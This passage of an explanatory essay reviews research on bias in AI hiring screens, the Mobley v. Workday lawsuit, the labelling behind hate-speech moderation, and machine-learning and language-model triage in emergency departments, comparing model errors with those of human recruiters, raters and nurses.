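They did the same for sex. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5. The method also worked when a college was the only clue to an applicant's race, which suggests that race, and not just the college's prestige, was affecting the decisions. It lowered the models' scores on a test of general knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. Employers can use the method only on models whose internal workings they can access, which excludes most commercial chat models.

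### Audits from 2026

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) help reconcile these findings in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, which tests 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 on the same task. Their design follows the human experiment closely. Each model saw 24,024 pairs of applicants for real entry-level jobs, identical except for a Black or white name, and answered yes or no to offering a phone interview. The prompt contained no warning about discrimination.

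The oldest model, GPT-3.5, favoured white names by 2.12 points. It gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of pairs. In the rest, it chose the white applicant 953 times and the Black applicant 443 times. Of the 13 later models, seven clearly favoured Black names, two did so by margins that could be due to chance given the number of models tested, and four showed no reliable difference. The largest gap was 3.01 points, in a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. GPT-3.5 was also the only model to favour men, while ten of the other twelve models tested for gender bias favoured women.

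The results so far depend on the model, the task and the prompt:

| Models | Task | Names favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Three embedding models | Match résumés to jobs, white names more common | White in 85.1% of tests, Black in 8.6% |
| Three embedding models | Match résumés to jobs, names equally common | Black in 51.9% of tests, white in 22.2% |
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | Yes or no, short prompt | White, by 2.1 points |
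| 13 chat models (2024–2026) | Yes or no, short prompt | Black, by up to 3.0 points, or neither |
| Chat models of 2024–2025 | Yes or no, with company details | Black, by up to 11 points |

Developers built the embedding models on a model trained only to predict text, then adapted them mainly for searching documents. Chat models also go through preference training, which developers use partly to discourage prejudice. Gao and colleagues think this training first made models overcorrect and then, as methods improved, brought them closer to neutrality. OpenAI's models fit that account: GPT-3.5 favored white applicants, GPT-4o mini slightly favored Black applicants, and GPT-5.4 mini showed no measurable difference. But the models also differ in size, design and training text, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

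GPT-3.5 plausibly inherited its fault from humans. Its preference ran in the same direction as that of human recruiters and was almost exactly as large as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues measured. The similar size is probably a coincidence, because a few words in the prompt can change the gap in a model. The shared direction is stronger evidence, and later models with different training do not have the preference. However, no test has yet changed only the training data.

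The preference for Black applicants in later models is a new fault, since American law forbids employers to decide by race in either direction. Recruiters lean the other way, so the models cannot have learned this preference by copying recruiters' decisions. It may be a side effect of efforts to remove the old fault, or the people who rated the models' answers may have had the same preference. None of these audits tested either explanation. These models would pass a test that checked only for discrimination against Black applicants.

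A single yes-or-no task can also miss much of a model's bias. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), models rated résumés with and without names. One version of Gemini rated an underqualified applicant lower with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name. Comparing only Black and white names would have shown little of this. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examines summaries instead of decisions, using 320 first names to test whether a name changes how a model describes an applicant. A slanted summary could lead a recruiter to discriminate even if the model makes no decision.

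The wording of the job advertisement also matters. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had six openly available models play job seekers of different races and rate their interest in advertisements from 1 to 10. Some advertisements used inclusive language, and others hinted at who would not fit in. For the second kind, the models gave their lowest ratings when playing Black job seekers, at about 6.8 for both men and women. These ratings do not contradict the other audits, because the models were guessing how an applicant would feel, not deciding whom to interview. A low rating may be an accurate guess, but it would do harm if a recruitment site used it to decide who sees the advertisement.

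### Mobley v. Workday

In the human experiment, discrimination was concentrated in certain large employers, so a Black applicant could improve their chances by applying elsewhere. Applying elsewhere helps less if the other companies use the same screening software. Derek Mobley makes an allegation of this kind against Workday, which supplies recruitment software to many large employers.

Mobley sued Workday in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

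Workday argued that it could not be liable because it was not the employer. In July 2024, the federal court in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday could be acting as an agent of the employers that use its tools. In May 2025, the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim.

In June 2026, the judge then refused to dismiss further claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday must now face class-action claims on behalf of Black applicants, women and older workers, according to Gao and colleagues. The suit also alleges disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. The judge called that position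 "odd" because it seemed to expose a Californian company to the laws of every other state and country instead (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

None of these rulings finds that Workday's software discriminated. When a company asks a judge to dismiss a claim, the judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether the alleged conduct would break the law. The rulings therefore leave open what data Workday used to train its tools, whether those data contained employers' past decisions, and whether the tools learned prejudice from them.

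Mobley may never need to prove any of that, because American law can hold a company liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group without good reason, even if nobody intended it. Evidence that the software rejected older or Black applicants at much higher rates could support such a claim, whatever caused the difference. A victory on that claim would therefore not show that the software inherited its fault from people.

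In the human experiment, Kline and colleagues found that discrimination varied little between the outside systems that run companies' hiring websites. This is limited evidence that screening algorithms did not cause the differences between companies. The finding predates the wide use of language models and Workday's purchase of HiredScore, which makes software for predicting whom to hire. Comparing the systems also can't reveal a fault that they might all share.

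To show that Workday's software inherited a human bias, the plaintiffs' experts would need the company's training records and a way to run its models. They could check whether past employers had favoured the same groups as the software, then retrain a model on different data or a different target to see whether its results changed. Paired applications sent from outside, like those in the human experiment, could show that the software treats two names differently, but not why.

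## Labelling hateful and rule-breaking posts

A social media platform that removes a post as hateful can't check that decision against a later outcome, as an employer can by seeing how its hires perform. Developers have therefore usually trained moderation software on labels that people gave to earlier posts. Many of these labellers are crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay and often see only the text. The software learns any mistake that most of the labellers make.

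Platforms promise that automated moderation will be faster and more consistent than human moderation, and that it will spare moderators some of the worst material. In March, Meta (2026) announced that AI would take over more of the moderation on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said AI would help it apply human judgement "more consistently across billions of pieces of content", respond faster with fewer wrongful removals, and take on repetitive reviews of graphic posts. In early tests, its systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

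Automated moderation can plausibly work faster than people and spare them from reading many disturbing posts, although someone still has to label such posts for training. Its consistency is less valuable if the standard it applies is wrong, as with the admissions program at St George's, which reproduced the bias of human selectors.

### Tweets in African American English

African American English is a dialect common among Black Americans. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tried phrases from it on Perspective, a tool from Google's parent company that scores how toxic a text is. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%, while "I saw his ass yesterday", which speakers of the dialect understand as harmless, scored 95%.

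Sap and colleagues then examined two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, with at least three workers per tweet in one and five in the other. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. In the first collection, the label "offensive" correlated with the dialect at 0.42. The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection and compared its labels for other tweets with the workers' labels.

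| Classifier's error | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| First collection: wrongly called a tweet offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| First collection: wrongly passed a tweet as harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Second collection: wrongly called a tweet abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Second collection: wrongly passed a tweet as harmless | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The classifiers were too strict with tweets in African American English and too lenient with white-aligned ones. They also went further than the workers, who had not called any of the tweets in the 46.3% offensive. The imaginary hiring judge's copy exaggerated in the same way. The problem did not show in overall accuracy. The first classifier was right about 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and only 87.5% of the white-aligned ones, presumably because workers had called so many of the tweets in African American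 English offensive.

Among tweets by people who had stated their race, the first classifier gave those by Black authors an average 20.0% probability of being "offensive", compared with 13.5% for those by white authors. The result therefore did not depend entirely on guessing dialect from words.

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five datasets and ran them all on the same two sets of tweets. One set came from users whose language resembled that of Black neighbourhoods, and the other from users whose language resembled that of white neighbourhoods.

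| Who labelled the training tweets | Label | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| American crowdworkers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Crowdworkers, nearly half in Venezuela | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

The ratio between the two groups ranged from 1.4 to 2.7, although the training method and the test tweets stayed the same. The size of the gap therefore depends on the training data, which is partial evidence for the third condition for an inherited fault. The evidence is only partial because the collections also used different categories, and every collection produced a classifier with a gap. Using activists chosen for their expertise did not prevent the gap either.

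Nobody had checked which of the test tweets were abusive, so part of the gap may reflect real differences in how often the two groups use strong language. Davidson and colleagues therefore compared only tweets containing the same word. Most gaps shrank and a few reversed. But among tweets containing one common insult for women, the classifier from the last row of the table still labelled 7.4% of the Black-aligned tweets as hate speech, compared with 2.7% of the other group's.

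Bias came from the way tweets were collected as well as from the raters. Researchers often found tweets for these collections by searching for suspect words, some of which are more common in African American English, so the dialect was overrepresented before anyone labelled the tweets.

### What raters know and what they believe

Sap and colleagues ran an experiment that isolates the raters' part. They asked crowdworkers about 1,351 tweets, using different workers for each of three versions of the task. Some workers saw only the tweet. Others also saw its likely dialect, with a note that dialect can indicate the author's race, and a third group had to consider the author's likely race. These are the results for tweets in African American English:

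| What workers considered | "Could offend someone" | "Offends me" |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The drop from 26.9% to 23.2% could be chance, but the other three are reliable. Giving workers a sentence or two of background removed between a fifth and a third of the "offensive" labels on the same tweets. Some workers may have softened their answers to avoid looking prejudiced, so some of the changed labels may not have been corrected mistakes. Sap and colleagues did not train a new classifier on the changed labels, which would have shown directly how much of the classifier's bias came from the raters' ignorance.

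Developers can also change the training instead of the labels. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) used adversarial training to discourage a classifier from relying on signs of African American English. This training substantially reduced false alarms on text in that dialect and barely affected how well the classifier detected hate speech.

Raters' political and racial beliefs matter too, but mostly for a different kind of post. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and answer questions about their views, including racist beliefs such as denying that racial inequality exists. People who scored high on racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as much less racist. The correlation was −0.57, which means these beliefs statistically account for about a third of the variation in ratings.

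For posts in African American English, the same beliefs had a correlation of only 0.09 with racism ratings, accounting for less than 1% of the variation. White and Black raters did not differ in how offensive they found these posts. In a second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, conservative raters did find the dialect somewhat more offensive. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites both patterns as evidence that labels reflect who does the labelling, but this evidence is strong for anti-Black posts and weak for dialect.

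That difference affects the remedy. A mixed pool of raters can partly cancel out prejudice that varies between them, but not a misreading that most of them share. Hiring more Black raters may do little to correct the shared misreading, and telling raters what the dialect means looks more promising.

*Annotators with Attitudes* also compared Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts with people's ratings of how racist the posts were. The scores correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of everyone else. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers call this part a pilot study.

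### Asking for facts or asking for a verdict

Even unprejudiced raters can produce labels that make a model too harsh. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues showed this in *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023) with four invented rulebooks: a dress code, a school meal policy, a list of dogs permitted in an apartment building, and guidelines for online forum comments. Each prohibited three features, such as obscene language in a comment or high sugar content in a meal.

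The researchers collected 2,000 images or comments for each rulebook and recruited crowdworkers to judge them in one of two ways:

- In the factual version, workers said whether each of the three features was present. They did not see the rule. The researchers counted a violation if a worker ticked any feature.
- In the rule version, workers read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer.

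Twenty people judged every item in each version. The factual version produced more violations under all four rulebooks, even though the two versions should logically give the same result, since an item breaks the rule exactly when it has one of the features. The gap averaged 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 for clothing and comments. The two versions differed significantly for 63% of borderline meals, those where at least a fifth of the factual raters disagreed with the rest.

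Balagopalan and colleagues then trained one model on the factual labels and another on the rule labels, and tested both against people's direct verdicts on new items. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and found violations where people had found none. The loss of accuracy was as large as if someone had replaced 20% to 40% of the training labels with noise. [A larger language model trained on factual labels gained about 2 points on the comments, while the smaller model gained 5.5 from switching to rule labels, although the results for comments varied a lot between training runs.]

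Prejudice is a poor explanation for this, because the gaps were largest for the rulebooks on lunches and apartment dogs, which people have little reason to be prejudiced about. Missing context doesn't explain it either. A significant gap remained when the researchers told factual raters the purpose of the judgement, for example that a comment should be respectful. It also made no difference whether people gave their verdict before or after ticking the features.

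The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm someone. They did not test this, but simple arithmetic shows how it would work. Someone who wants to do the least harm should find a violation only if:

probability of a violation > harm of a false accusation ÷ (harm of a false accusation + harm of a missed violation)

If a false accusation and a missed violation are equally harmful, a rater should be at least 50% sure before reporting a violation. If a false accusation is twice as harmful, the threshold rises to 67%. A rater who is 60% sure that a comment is obscene will then tick "obscene" in the factual version and answer "no violation" in the rule version, without contradiction or ill will.

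Workers may also flag more items in the factual version because they answer three questions about each one. A worker who wrongly ticks each absent feature 10% of the time will report a violation in 27% of harmless items. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because workers also ticked 11 of the 12 individual features less often in the rule version.

This experiment meets the third condition for inheritance better than most evidence in this field, because the researchers changed the labels but kept the items and the type of model, and the harshness changed. But it fails the first condition. People who judge violations directly are not this harsh, so the model has a fault that the moderators it replaces lack, and the developers introduced it by asking raters the wrong question. Balagopalan and colleagues suspect that this is standard practice, because factual labels are cheap to reuse,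 and name Perspective as an example. They recommend that developers disclose what they asked raters and test every model against people's direct judgments of violations.

### Language models as moderators

A large language model can apply a written policy without training on posts labelled by raters, but it has still learned from people, and chat models can have the hidden prejudice about dialect mentioned earlier.

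In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) added explicit signs of the speaker's ethnicity, or implicit ones such as dialect, to posts and checked whether language models changed their verdict on whether a post was hateful. The models did change some verdicts, at rates that depended on the ethnicity, although larger models changed fewer. A changed verdict can be correct, because some words are insults from an outsider but friendly within a group. Human raters in the 2019 experiment also changed their labels when they learned about the author. Judging the models requires knowing whether each change brought the verdict closer to what the post meant, which a count of changed verdicts cannot show.

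Models also differ in what they flag as hateful. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Perspective, using 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups, according to TUN's *Divergence in AI Models' Hate Speech Detection Revealed in New Study*. The Annenberg School for Communication explains that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of Mistral's systems flagged a sentence calling a group "great people" if it used a slur for them, while others gave more weight to the friendly meaning. The systems were also better at catching hate against legally protected groups than against others. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so these particular differences may no longer exist.

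Instructions can also change the standard a model applies. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) had four models answer as people with different personality types, and both the persona and the choice of model changed the labels. On one set of tweets, most models disagreed with the original labels more than 70% of the time under most personas. These appear to be the tweets from which Sap and colleagues' first classifier learned to flag African American English, so the models may be right in some of the disagreements, but surely not in most of them.

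Political differences between models are harder to trace to training. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026), a study of ideological bias in hate-speech detection, concludes that differences between models should not be interpreted through safety training alone. It favours looking at the censorship in each model as its developer deploys it.

*xList-Hate* (2026) notes that models often disagree and proposes detecting hate speech with a checklist, which makes it easier to see why a system flagged a post. But the checklist resembles the factual version of Balagopalan's task, so developers should check that splitting a rule into questions doesn't make the system harsher than people applying the whole rule.

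### Replacing the reviewers

Platforms now use these systems to replace human reviewers as well as to help them. By June 2026, language models were handling half of the review requests that Meta used to send to people, and the company planned to raise that to 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The Financial Times reported these figures, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), and Meta itself gave the 50% figure, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). TikTok is also cutting moderators as it moves to "AI-first" moderation, and some of the workers it fired are fighting back, according to Elton's *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (2026).

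Meta trained its models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise. This is sensible by Balagopalan's reasoning, because a ruling on an appeal is a direct verdict on whether a post broke the rules. But the models can also learn the reviewers' consistent mistakes. Appeals also contain little about posts that reviewers wrongly left up, or about wrongful removals that users did not appeal because they did not expect to win.

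If Meta later trains on its models' own decisions, bias could compound up to the limit that Taori and Hashimoto proved. Their example uses nine model labels for every human label, the same ratio Meta is aiming for with some content.

Meta says its models make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations, but some of its employees disagree. One told the Financial Times that the models still remove or hide harmless posts and that the rollout has too little oversight, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. In November, employees told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that users find it harder to get mistakes corrected (summarised in Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Some teams have lost half or two-thirds of their staff, according to a passage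 quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026).

Both accounts could be true, because mistakes can fall overall while rising for one group of users. Suppose human reviewers wrongly remove 100 posts, 80 in standard English and 20 in African American English. A system that wrongly removes 57 and 30 makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more in African American English. Meta says it tests its systems for bias, but it has not broken down the figures it has given by dialect or language.

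### Whose judgement counts

People disagree about where the limit for offensive posts should be, whereas a speed limit is already set when a driver breaks it. Bias is error measured from a right answer, so without an agreed limit the word has no fixed meaning.

The usual practice of taking a majority vote settles the matter by accident. Suppose 30% of one group of raters would call a certain joke hateful, and 80% of another group would. Then:

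share calling it hateful = 30% + 50% × (second group's share of the raters)

The majority label changes once the second group makes up 40% of the raters. A classifier that always picks the likelier label will therefore remove almost none of these jokes if the group's share is 38%, and almost all of them if it is 42%. Whoever recruited the raters decided whether the jokes would be removed, probably without knowing it.

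One answer is to write a detailed policy and have raters apply it whatever their own opinions. This makes labels more uniform and makes the choice of values explicit, so people can criticise it. But raters must still decide what a post means, and Sap and colleagues found dialect bias in datasets whose raters had worked from detailed definitions.

Another approach is to give more weight to the people whom hateful posts target, since they suffer the harm. *Annotators with Attitudes* urges developers to shift power towards them. But choosing raters by race is a crude way to do this. In that study, Black raters gave the anti-Black posts an average offensiveness score of 3.85 out of 5, and white raters gave them 3.59. This gap was much smaller than the one associated with raters' beliefs.

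The same paper suggests having models predict how different groups would rate a post instead of combining their ratings into one vote. A platform could then see that people disagree about a post before acting on it. It would still have to choose how many objections justify removal, and the paper mentions digital juries as a way to keep the platform from making that choice alone. Balagopalan and colleagues propose collecting new verdicts under conditions designed to limit prejudice, with representative groups taking part, and they acknowledge that this costs much more than reusing old labels.

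Much of the dialect problem can be addressed without agreement about values, because it concerns what phrases mean. People who speak the dialect can tell whether a phrase is a greeting or a threat. A platform could give raters that information, as the 2019 experiment did, and then measure wrongful removals separately for each dialect. But better information about language will not settle whether to remove a racist joke that everyone understands.

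## Sorting patients in emergency departments

An emergency department can't treat everyone at once, so a nurse sorts patients on arrival by how urgently they need care (triage). Ranking a patient too low (under-triage) can delay treatment they need to survive, while ranking one too high (over-triage) takes up beds and staff that others need. Within hours, the patient's record usually shows what treatment they received, so hospitals, unlike social media platforms, can often check whether a quick judgement was right.

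Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which has five levels. Level 1 patients need life-saving treatment immediately, and level 2 patients have a high-risk condition and should not wait. The nurse sorts everyone else by how many kinds of resource, such as blood tests, scans or intravenous drugs, they will probably need. Patients who need two or more are level 3, those who need one are level 4, and those who need none are level 5. Levels 3 to 5 thus depend partly on the nurse's forecast of what doctors will order.

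Developers promise that a crowded waiting room will not affect how software sorts patients. *Improving Emergency Department ESI Acuity Assignment Using Machine Learning* (Ivanov, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) describes a triage model called KATE as "unaffected by the external pressures that can cause under triage", and suggests that it may also reduce racial and social bias. Dana Sax, an emergency doctor who studies triage, expects carefully designed software to improve the "quality, safety, and equity" of emergency care, according to AHRQ's *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department*.

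### How often nurses mis-sort patients

*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) is the largest measurement of the human error rate. It covers about 5.3 million adult visits to 21 hospitals in northern California between 2016 and 2020. Five emergency doctors and three nurses agreed which later events would show that a patient had been given the wrong level. For example, level 3 was not urgent enough if the patient went on to need a life-saving treatment or certain critical drugs, and too urgent if the patient needed fewer than two kinds of resource. A computer then applied these definitions to every visit.

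| Patients | Ranked too low | Ranked too high |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.3% | 28.9% |
| Black | 4.0% | 34.6% |
| White (non-Hispanic) | 3.1% | 26.0% |
| Aged 18–29 | 3.3% | 41.1% |
| Aged 80 or over | 3.0% | 16.6% |

The under-triage rate of 3.3% is low mainly because few patients are critically ill. Of the patients who turned out to need critical treatment, nurses had put only 65.9% in levels 1 or 2. The rest included people with strokes and septic shock.

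After adjusting for factors such as vital signs, other illnesses and neighbourhood, Sax and colleagues found that Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk than white patients of being ranked too low, and a 4.6% higher risk of being ranked too high. Patients aged 80 or over had a 34% lower risk than those aged 18 to 29 of being ranked too low, and a 30% lower risk of being ranked too high.

Nurses made more errors with young adults in both directions, by similar amounts, which looks more like noise than bias. With Black patients, the increase was much larger on the low side, which suggests bias as well as noise. A model that copied these nurses would average out much of the noise but keep the bias.

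The over-triage figures depend on doctors' decisions too. Earlier research cited in *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* (2025) found that Black patients receive less thorough medical investigations than white patients. If a doctor orders too few tests, a correctly ranked patient will look over-triaged. This may explain some of the apparent over-triage of Black patients.

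### Copying the nurse's level

The simplest way to build a triage model is to train it to predict the level a nurse would assign. *Interpretable Deep Learning System for Identifying Critical Patients* describes a Korean model of this kind, which matched the hospital's triage levels about 73% of the time. Like Franglen's figure at St George's, that score measures agreement with the staff rather than accuracy.

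KATE's developer, Mednition, tried to correct the nurses' errors before training. It started with 147,052 usable records from two hospitals. Three emergency clinicians reviewed 19,652 of them and changed the triage level in 59%. The most common change, in 4,991 records, was from level 3 up to level 2. The records they didn't review kept the nurse's level.

Ivanov and colleagues tested KATE on 729 other patients, for whom clinicians had agreed on the right level. They also tested a version trained without the corrections, which shows what copying alone achieves.

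| Correct level | Triage nurses | KATE without corrections | KATE with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 59.8% | 71.1% | 75.9% |
| Level 2 | 41.4% | 68.3% | 80.0% |
| Level 3 | 76.9% | 82.3% | 82.7% |
| Level 4 | 67.6% | 75.7% | 75.7% |
| Level 5 | 22.8% | 33.7% | 50.0% |

Copying alone produced about 11 of the 16 points of improvement, as Goldberg's formulas would predict. The gain at level 2 is surprising, because nurses assigned most of those patients to the wrong level. If nurses had a 41% chance of being right about every level 2 patient, a vote among them would have been less accurate than individual nurses were. Their accuracy probably varied a lot between kinds of patient, with level 2 still the most common answer for many kinds.

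The corrections made almost no difference at levels 3 and 4 but a large one at levels 2 and 5. Nurses tended to place patients at both ends of the scale too close to the middle, and the uncorrected model did the same to a lesser extent. This tendency meets all three conditions for an inherited fault: it was in the human data, it appeared in the trained system, and it shrank when the developer changed the labels. However, the study's clinicians both corrected the training records and decided the right answers for the test, so some of the gain may come from KATE learning their particular habits.

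KATE's under-triage rate was 9.7%, compared with 19.8% for the nurses and an average of 11.8% for the three clinicians working individually. Its over-triage rate was 14.4%, compared with 20.4% for the nurses and 12.9% for the clinicians. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the nurses, who had seen the patients. A nurse who chose a more urgent level because a patient looked grey and sweaty would be counted as wrong if the written record didn't justify it.

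Mednition's method of choosing records for review also has a gap, because the clinicians saw only records where an early version of KATE disagreed with the nurse. If nurses consistently rank some kind of patient too low, the model learns to do the same, so it agrees with them and nobody reviews those records. The method works well for finding scattered mistakes but tends to miss those that nurses share and the model has copied.

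The test included only 14 children who should have been at level 2. The nurses and KATE each got 4 of them right, while the individual clinicians got between 8 and 12. With so few cases, the result could be chance, or KATE's training data may have included too few seriously ill children, but copying didn't solve the problem in this test.

To limit racial bias, Mednition left ethnicity, income and location out of the model's inputs. That doesn't remove the influence of race from the triage levels nurses assigned or from their notes on a patient's pain and history. The expert reviewers worked from the same notes, so they could not have accounted for a symptom that a nurse had played down or omitted. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that KATE mitigates racial and social bias, but they report no error rates by race, and Mednition funded the study. TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing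 ED triage* reports that hospitals have since adopted the system, including UMass Memorial Health, which expanded its use after a trial in two departments.

### Predicting what happens to the patient

Developers can avoid the nurse's level altogether and train a model on later events. An early example is Raita, Goto and colleagues (2019), in *Emergency department triage prediction of clinical outcomes using machine learning models*, who used American survey data from 2007 to 2015. Levin (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, explains how a tool now in use, TriageGO, works. It estimates the probability of three outcomes from information available on arrival, including age, sex, vital signs and the main complaint:

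- critical care, meaning admission to intensive care or death in hospital;
- emergency surgery, meaning an operation within 12 hours of leaving the emergency department;
- admission to hospital.

The tool recommends level 1 or 2 if the probability of critical care or emergency surgery is high enough. For other patients, it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the probability of admission. The nurse sees the recommendation with a short explanation and can overrule it.

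A nurse's habit of ranking certain patients too low can still enter the model indirectly, even though the model is no longer trained to predict the level the nurse assigns. A patient given a low level may wait longer and get fewer tests, and a doctor who has less evidence of serious illness may send the patient home. The model then learns from the discharge that such patients are at low risk.

Admission is also a human decision, and Sax and colleagues cite research showing that emergency doctors' admission decisions can vary twofold. The model will reproduce any preference that most doctors share. If doctors admit 40% of one group and 30% of another that is equally ill, a cut-off of 35% between levels 3 and 4 will put the two groups in different levels, yet the model's estimates will look perfect when checked against actual admissions. Like spending, admission is a flawed proxy for medical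 need. Doctors also choose who goes to intensive care, though probably with less room for discretion. Death is not a doctor's decision, but it is too rare to distinguish between most patients.

Seven Mount Sinai hospitals compared a model's predictions of admission with those of more than 500 nurses, over nearly 50,000 visits. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not significantly improve accuracy, according to *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. The study compared only how well the nurses and the model predicted doctors' decisions.

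Ivanov and colleagues object that some patients need help at once and then recover quickly. Someone with very low blood sugar, a severe allergic reaction or an opioid overdose may die without treatment but go home a few hours after getting it. If such patients are neither admitted nor sent to intensive care, a model trained on those outcomes may rank similar patients low. Nurses also have trouble with low blood sugar. Among level 3 patients whom Sax and colleagues counted as under-triaged because they later needed a critical drug, about half had received concentrated glucose to treat it. A model trained on admissions could easily make the same mistake without learning it from nurses.

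### Outcome-trained support in three departments

Taylor and colleagues tested TriageGO in three emergency departments of one American health system and published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They compared the 180 days before each department introduced the tool with the 180 days after, between May 2021 and April 2023, for a total of 174,648 visits. Levin, who works for Danaher, a medical company that owns the tool's vendor, reports the main effects in a later analysis of the same data:

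| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in levels 1–2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Patients in level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Patients in levels 4–5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median time in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

After adjusting for other changes, the researchers attributed about 16 of the 19 minutes saved to the tool. Less urgent patients can often go to a fast-track area where they don't need a bed. The three departments handled 9.6% more visits without extra space or staff.

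The shift to lower levels would be an improvement if nurses had been ranking too many people too high, as they did in California, but dangerous if some of the patients moved down were seriously ill. The number of patients in levels 1 and 2 barely changed, from 22,769 before to 22,721 after, which is mildly reassuring. But neither the distribution of levels nor the time saved shows whether nurses missed fewer emergencies. The study also had no comparison group of similar departments working without the tool over the same period, which included much of the COVID-19 pandemic, so its results depend heavily on the adjustment.

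Romero Milà and Coggan estimate that replacing nurses' triage levels with an algorithm's could reduce racial disparities with little effect on how long patients stay. When they compared the two, the disparities were concentrated among patients whom the algorithm considered low-risk but nurses ranked higher. Nurses more often gave the benefit of the doubt to white patients than to Black or Hispanic patients with comparable symptoms. The disparities were small or absent among patients whom both nurses and the algorithm considered high-risk.

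That estimate assumes that the algorithm identifies low-risk patients fairly. It also assumes that the algorithm's level replaces the nurse's, but in practice nurses can overrule the software. If they mostly overrule it to give white patients more urgent levels, the gap will return. A hospital could check for this by recording how often nurses change the recommended level for each group.

### Changing only the patient's social description

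Large language models can read a nurse's notes and suggest an urgency level without training on a hospital's past decisions, but researchers sometimes still grade them against those decisions. *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?* (Berthold, 2024) describes a study at the University of California, San Francisco that compared a model's judgements with the levels nurses assigned in 251,000 visits. This method counts a model's correct answer as an error whenever the nurse was wrong.

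Omar and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*. They wrote each of 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social details, such as race, income, housing or sexual orientation. Nine models produced more than 1.7 million answers.

All nine models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, and advanced scans more often for high-income patients, according to the review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. They recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as for others.

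The models tended to rank Black patients as more urgent, whereas the nurses in California tended to do the opposite, so the models can't have learned this by copying decisions like those. The same was true of the chat models that favoured Black job applicants. Sending gay patients for mental health assessments, however, resembles an old human prejudice, and sending richer patients for more scans resembles what happens in many health systems. Both could come from the text the models learned from. Researchers would have to change the training text to establish that, and they would have to give clinicians the same 32 versions to find out whether the models are more prejudiced than clinicians.

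Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, compared language models with conventional models on emergency triage. The language models coped better with missing data and with patients unlike those in the training data, but this evidently didn't guarantee equal treatment, because the study also found biases across combinations of sex and race.

Some of these systems have been compared with human staff. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (2026) compared nurses and two chat models on the triage of about 1,500 children, taking doctors' triage levels as correct. The nurses agreed with the doctors on 53.1% of the children. ChatGPT 4o did better, at 76.1%, and Grok 3 did worse, at 47.0%.

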